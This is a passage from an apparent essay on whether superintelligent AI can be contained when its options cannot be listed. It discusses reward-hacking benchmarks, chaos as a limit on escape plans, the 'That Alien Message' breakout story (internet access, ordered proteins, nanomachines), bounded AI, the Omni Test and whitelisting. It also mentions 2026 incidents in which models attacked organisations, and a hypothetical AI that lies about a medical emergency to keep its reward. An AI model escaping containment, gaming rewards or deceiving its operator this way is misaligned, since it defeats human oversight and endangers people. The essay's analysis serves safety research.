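The evolved radio is a harder case for the objection. Layzell could have listed "stray signals from the surroundings", and in effect he did so when he excluded mains hum. But to block every such signal, he would have needed to know every way the surroundings could affect the board, including through the air, the power supply and his own oscilloscope. Listing a category broad enough to include the next unexpected option may therefore not help anyone block it.

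In the airline ticket case, the natural category, "ways around a rule", is too broad. A model that avoided everything in it would have turned away a customer it could legitimately help.

Knowing the category doesn't help much in predicting what a particular model will do, either. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted four types of flaws in 21 text games. A model's tendency to exploit flaws in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. Results also varied widely among flaws of the same type, partly because some were easier to discover.

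*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates ranging from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model. One of the two Claude models was Opus 4.5, which found an unexpected solution in the airline test. The results are consistent because that solution was legitimate, but a rate of zero covers only the exploits that a benchmark can detect.

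### What would count against the claim?

A claim about strategies that nobody can foresee may look impossible to test, because if people can't name a dangerous option, a defender can answer that the claim predicts exactly this. Barnett and colleagues make a related complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI. They don't demand an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if all its predictions are about future superintelligent AIs and none can be tested on earlier systems. They compare believing such a theory to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office, which is logically possible but which nobody should believe without specific evidence.

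Their essay is mainly about AI motives and never mentions the Arbital article, so the complaint applies only partly to the article. The article doesn't claim that an AI has secret plans. A closer comparison would be someone who admits that they can't list everything the colleague might have put in the cookies.

Still, the article's operational claim, that any given superintelligence has at least a 1/3 chance of being uncontainable, concerns machines that nobody can yet examine. If the chance were exactly 1/3 for each machine and the cases were independent, the probability that people could contain all of the first ten would be (2/3)^10, or about 1.7 per cent. Containing all ten would therefore be strong evidence that the figure is too high, but people would have to build ten superintelligences to get that evidence.

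The underlying premises are much easier to test. Before a trial, testers could list every option they can think of, individually or by category, and seal the list. The categories would have to be narrow enough to exclude some options, since "the AI does something unexpected" covers everything. Agents of increasing ability would then attempt the same task, and independent judges would count how often the best-scoring attempt used an option missing from the list. Benchmarks with planted flaws can't measure this, because their designers start from options they already know.

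Yudkowsky's argument suggests that unlisted options should score better than listed ones more often as agents become more capable, and more often in tasks with more connections to the outside world. If unlisted options still hardly ever scored better after several generations of models, even in tasks with open networks and physical equipment, that would be strong evidence against the argument. This would be true even if agents kept finding unlisted options.

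OpenAI's continual tests could produce similar evidence. If each new model attacks the same containment as its predecessors and finds no route that they missed, that would suggest that few routes remain to be found, at least by searchers of roughly that ability. If each new model instead finds routes that the previous one missed, the list of known routes was never close to complete.

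## Can an AI be bounded, or made safe without a list?

People don't need a complete list of an AI's options if something else keeps the harmful ones out of its reach. The laws of physics, the AI's ignorance of the world, or limits on its abilities might do that. If none of these does, people could try to build an AI that wouldn't harm them even if every option were open to it.

### What science rules out

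Some things are impossible for any agent. Yudkowsky gives the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. This would require reducing the number of protons in each nucleus from 82 to 79, which no reagent can do because chemical reactions only rearrange the electrons around atoms. Chemists know these rules so well that even a superintelligence is very unlikely to find an exception.

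This limit rules out only one method of getting the result, though. Physicists have made tiny amounts of gold from lead in particle accelerators, and anyone who just wants gold can buy it. A physical limit would make an AI safe only if it blocked every route to the harmful outcome, which brings back the problem of listing the routes.

Other limits concern control. The pebble in Arbital's notes does pull on the Moon, but only very slightly. A 100-gram pebble accelerates the Moon by about 4.5 × 10^-29 metres per second squared. If it pulled in one direction for a year, it would move the Moon by less than a four-thousandth of the width of an atom, and a parked lorry would move the Moon much further.

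An agent can influence something without controlling it. To control it, the agent has to know roughly which action leads to which result and act precisely enough to get the result it wants.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

The precision this requires depends on the system. In chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially, so the required precision soon becomes impossible to achieve. Heninger (2023) works out an example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Three round discs of radius R stand in a triangle, with gaps of at least L between them. A ball moves among them without friction, and the player tries to keep it bouncing there for as long as possible.

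Suppose the player's aim is uncertain by a tiny distance db₀, so that the ball could be on either of two parallel paths that far apart. If b is the distance by which a path misses the centre of the disc, and θ is the angle at which the ball strikes the surface, then b = R sin θ. The two paths therefore strike at angles that differ by dθ = db₀ / (R cos θ). Each path bounces off at the same angle at which it arrived, so the two now diverge by 2dθ. Once they have crossed the gap, the distance between them is

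db₁ ≥ 2L dθ = (2L / (R cos θ)) db₀ ≥ (2L / R) db₀.

With L = 5 cm and R = 2 cm, the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An initial error of 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, reaches 10^-10 × 5^12 metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so the player can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disc. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from predicting much better, because measuring the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain.

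By the same formula, a player who can place the ball to within a millimetre loses track of it after about two bounces. Placing it ten million times more precisely lets the player track it for only ten more bounces.

Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. According to Heninger, professionals catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and return it to them. They win by keeping the ball out of the places where they can't predict it.

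### Chaos and escape plans

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), part of the same investigation, applies this to a kind of story about AI escaping confinement. In the story, the AI says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that is too complicated for people to follow and ends with factories that kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such plans ridiculous because the outcome will depend on something chaotic somewhere along the chain. It also admits that few people's worries about AI depend on this story.

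Chaos may also limit how well an AI can manipulate people. If an AI could simulate a person exactly, it could try out thousands of sentences on the simulation and say whichever one worked. But chaos in networks of neurons can amplify small errors in less than a second, so even a perfect copy of a brain might soon behave differently from the original. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) concludes that precise, long-term control over a person may be out of reach. That is plausible, but an AI could still manipulate people in the ordinary ways con artists do, which don't require simulating a brain.

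Critics reply that the general argument would rule out human achievements as well. People carry out long plans in the same chaotic world by looking for its regular parts. Showing that chaos protects people from a superintelligence would require showing that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities, and that no plan can avoid or change the chaotic parts. Engineers can sometimes control a chaotic system. A double pendulum swings unpredictably when left alone, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

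An agent can also correct its course as it goes. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success. If the agent must fix every step in advance, the plan works about 35 per cent of the time. If it can see when a step has failed and retry it once, the plan works about 90 per cent of the time. Chaos is therefore a much bigger obstacle to an AI that sends one message and never learns what happened than to one that can keep watching and acting. One commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* similarly argues that an agent that loses contact with a chaotic system also loses control of it. This suggests that, for containment, preventing an AI from seeing its effects may matter as much as restricting its output.

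Hardly any of the twelve ways to win at chess run into this limit. Bribing the opponent with candy, drugging them and switching the pieces each take a step or two. Choosing a move likely to fool them requires only a guess about their psychology, not an exact forecast of their thoughts. Only the eleventh way, in which the AI builds a radio and eventually rearranges the universe, involves a long chain of steps, and even there the AI could check each stage before starting the next. Chaos alone doesn't rule out nanotechnology, though it may turn out to be infeasible for other reasons.

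### How much can an AI work out from very little?

Alice wanted to keep her AI harmless partly by keeping it ignorant, with three layers of simulation and no hint that people existed. Yudkowsky had already argued against that idea in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, which the notes to the Arbital article cite as a central example.

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern that carries 4,194,304 bits over about a month and a half. Scientists come to think the bits form a flat picture of objects in another universe, whose space has five dimensions. A second picture arrives ten years later and a third ten years after that, and by then people have worked out much of the other universe's physics. They conclude that they are living in a simulation and that the beings who run it are slow and not very bright.

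In the analogy, people are the AI and the aliens simulating them are its programmers. Over an immense span of time, people learn the aliens' psychology and persuade them to provide Internet access. People then break into computers, order proteins from laboratories, and trick someone into mixing the vials, which produces the first nanomachines. By then, only three days have passed for the aliens since they began talking to their simulation.

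Yudkowsky adds a claim that drew more criticism than the story. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The theory might not be its leading hypothesis, but the AI would be considering it.

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal disputed this at length in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The main objection is that far too many theories fit a few frames. The apple might fall because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, or because the ground pulls on everything equally. Two apples falling side by side attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, which is too weak to move them visibly closer, so the frames look like evidence against the idea that masses attract. A gentle breeze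 pushes on an apple billions of times harder, and Henry Cavendish needed a purpose-built apparatus, shielded from draughts, to measure this kind of attraction. titotal also asks readers to study a picture of an apple and one of some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made without either Newton's gravity or Einstein's.

Some readers partly defended Yudkowsky. One argued that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind that found curved geometry easy, in which case the AI would have no reason to start with Newton. titotal agreed that Einstein's theory could be simpler for somebody who knew all the physics Einstein knew, but said that three frames of an apple don't contain that physics. The reader didn't try to defend the three-frame claim.

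I think titotal is right about the apple, at least if the AI is supposed to be confident enough in the theory to use it. But this doesn't refute the story, because its scientists have millions of bits and decades to study them. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a theoretical limit, because each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. He argues that this limit is extremely generous, since twenty perfectly informative bits could single out one theory in a million. Real observations are far less informative, because most of what a camera records repeats what it has already recorded.

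*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, another critique, adds that having enough information isn't the same as being able to use it. It compares discovering gravity to finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The map contains the answer, but for a couple of hundred cities, trying every route would take longer than the age of the universe. The example partly undermines the critique, because by 2006 mathematicians had found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points, using methods that avoid nearly all of that work. Anyone who judged the difficulty by the number of routes would have badly underestimated what a cleverer search could do.

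Even so, the essay seems right on its larger point that intelligence depends heavily on stored knowledge, so an AI that starts out knowing nothing will need a lot of data. That need could help people contain an AI they deliberately kept ignorant, but not a language model, which learns from a large part of what people have written, including physics textbooks.

Whether such models can invent theories as Einstein did is a separate question. In January, Zahavy (2026) argued in *LLMs can't jump* that they lacked a mechanism for producing new explanations when data are scarce. By November, Claude had proposed central ideas in Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean community checked and certified. That makes it risky to rely on models being unable to invent theories, even if mathematics is different from physics. And an AI that draws poor conclusions isn't necessarily safer. The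 Claude models that attacked real organisations in 2026 did so partly because they wrongly believed they were in a simulation.

### Limiting what an AI can do

People could make an AI very good at one thing and poor at the things it would need to cause a catastrophe, instead of keeping it ignorant of everything. A 2025 proposal called Bounded AI develops this idea. It describes a space with one dimension for each ability. A "Goldilocks zone" in that space contains systems that are able enough to deliver most of the benefits people want from superintelligence, but lack the combination of abilities that would make them uncontrollable. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an early example of a bounded system. It is far better than people at its task and has no ability to deceive them.

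A bounded AI also has to work in a domain whose effects don't spill over into the rest of the world, or spill over slowly enough for people to notice and stop them. The more damage it could do, or the less certain people are about its limits, the more confident they need to be that they can interrupt it. The proposal therefore requires people to understand the domain well enough to establish these bounds, which excludes dangerous domains they understand poorly, such as AI safety research.

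Richness makes this condition hard to meet, because people can't easily set firm limits on what could happen in a rich domain. A domain may look closed only because nobody has noticed a connection to the outside. Drug design, for example, affects the people who take the drugs, even though it seems to be only about molecules. Much of the knowledge that helps a chemist avoid making a poison would also help someone make one.

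AlphaFold suggests that people may be able to bound an AI in a rich domain if the AI's own search is narrow. Proteins are deeply entangled with the real world, but AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence and doesn't search for ways to affect the world. People could still misuse its predictions, but the program would not search for a way around its limits.

It is less clear that this will work for jobs that require planning and general knowledge. The authors were somewhat encouraged by the uneven abilities of AI models in early 2025, when OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play perfect tic-tac-toe, though they weren't sure the unevenness would last. By late 2026, general-purpose models from one company had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and broken into other organisations' computers. Developers who want a bounded AI will probably have to create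 the gaps in its abilities deliberately.

### Safe even with unlimited power

Yudkowsky preferred not to rely on such gaps. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, or Omni Test, tells designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome by choosing it. If the AI would then do something terrible, they should treat that as a bug, even if they are sure it will never have such power.

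The page compares this to a rocket whose software would crash and blow up the engines if four planets lined up. NASA would fix the fault even if the next alignment were a century away, because the crash would show that the software was handling some more general case incorrectly.

An AI can pass the test by stopping to ask, so it doesn't need to use unlimited power well, or at all. If programmers plan to watch an AI for sudden gains in ability and pause it themselves, the plan works only if they can react in time. Arbital suggests building the AI to detect such a gain itself and pause until someone has approved it. Physical barriers can still serve as a second line of defence. For example, people might put an AI that doesn't want unapproved contact with the outside world inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, in case they are wrong about what it wants.

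Alice's provability oracle fails by this standard. She designed it for an AI that had turned against its makers, and it is safe only because the AI can do nothing except submit a proof to a checker. More generally, according to the notes to the article on rich domains, anyone who builds an agent because they believe they have found an exception to the rule of richness is violating the Omni Test.

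The test is hard to apply because nobody can make an AI omniscient and see what it does. Designers have to predict its behaviour from how it works, and with today's neural networks they mostly can't. Limiting an AI's goals can also have unexpected results. Suppose an AI gets a reward only while its operator stays in a sealed room with it, so that it has no reason to care about the world outside. The operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the AI gets more reward by saying no, because the operator would leave after a yes.

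In a comment on the page, a reader who is almost certainly Paul Christiano objects that the standard is very ambitious and may be unnecessary. Another reader calls him Paul, and Christiano was discussing Arbital's related pages in March 2016. He asks whether a system or world with many AIs must stay safe even if one becomes omniscient and the others don't. He doesn't expect such large gaps in power to open up without the other AIs noticing, and he thinks people can say fairly precisely how small a gap has to be to be safe.

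The reply, evidently Yudkowsky's, is that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead, and then limit that part or shut down. He asks what would otherwise make the system safe. Another commenter points out that Paul had called the scenario unlikely, not safe.

The disagreement is mostly about whether designers may rely on an estimate of what an AI can reach. Engineers rely on estimates all the time, such as the heaviest load a bridge will have to carry. But an AI may search for options beyond the estimate, and such estimates have already been wrong. In the 2026 incidents, the models gained options that nobody intended them to have, without any leap in intelligence. This supports Yudkowsky's view that safety shouldn't depend on the AI lacking an option, but it doesn't settle Christiano's question, which was about gaps in power between AIs.

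### Does a whitelist need a list?

Whitelisting is Arbital's main suggestion for coping with options that nobody foresaw. A blacklist lets an AI do anything people haven't forbidden, whereas a whitelist lets it do only what they have approved, so they don't have to foresee an option to rule it out. Suppose a new technology increases an AI's options from 1,000 to a million. If people have blacklisted ten, the AI can now choose from 999,990, but if they have whitelisted ten, it can still choose only from those ten.

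A whitelist taken literally would make the AI useless, though, because no two plans are identical in every detail. The AI has to be allowed plans that are *similar* to approved ones, and someone has to decide what counts as similar. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives a numerical example. Someone has a rule in mind, and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit it but 4, 14 and 28 don't. The simplest guess is "all odd numbers", which also allows 9^999. A more cautious guess is "all odd numbers between 3 and 19". The most cautious guess, "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", allows nothing new.

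The page's practical example is an AI asked to make a burrito that is safe to eat. With a blacklist, people would have to show it burritos poisoned with botulinum toxin, then with ricin, then with radioactive iodine, and hope they hadn't missed anything. With a cautious whitelist, they would show it a few good burritos, and it would make a similar one. It would also buy the ingredients and cook them, as people usually do, instead of assembling the burrito with nanomachines. If an unusual step seemed much better, it could flag the step and ask.

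The listing problem comes back here in a milder form. Suppose the rule in the number example was "odd primes". The cautious guess, odd numbers from 3 to 19, still wrongly includes 9 and 15. Two wrong numbers are far better than the infinitely many in "all odd numbers", but an AI that searches for the highest score could settle on 9 or 15. Arbital admits that a powerful search may find whatever dangerous cases a cautious rule lets through, and its *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* treats cautious concepts and cautious planning as unsolved.

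An AI can also get past a whitelist by combining permitted steps. In the airline test, upgrading a ticket and changing a flight were both permitted, and only the sequence was unexpected. A whitelist of individual steps would have allowed that sequence, while a whitelist of whole plans might have blocked it, along with many harmless plans.

Christiano (2016) doubted that special work on cautious concepts would help. If people hope that an AI will extend "burrito" to new cases as they intend, he saw little chance of success. If they instead define a burrito as whatever some checking process would accept, an AI that can learn which things will definitely pass has a strong incentive to stick to those, without any special method. But safety then depends entirely on the checking process, and people won't test for a poison they don't know about.

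A whitelist still fails more safely than a blacklist when people forget something. The AI may use a bad option that they left off a blacklist, but if they leave a good option off a whitelist, it does without that option or asks. Mistakes about similarity can still be dangerous, but people can make the rule stricter when the stakes are high and accept a less useful AI. That may be hard to accept, since the plans people most want from a superintelligence are the ones they would never have thought of.
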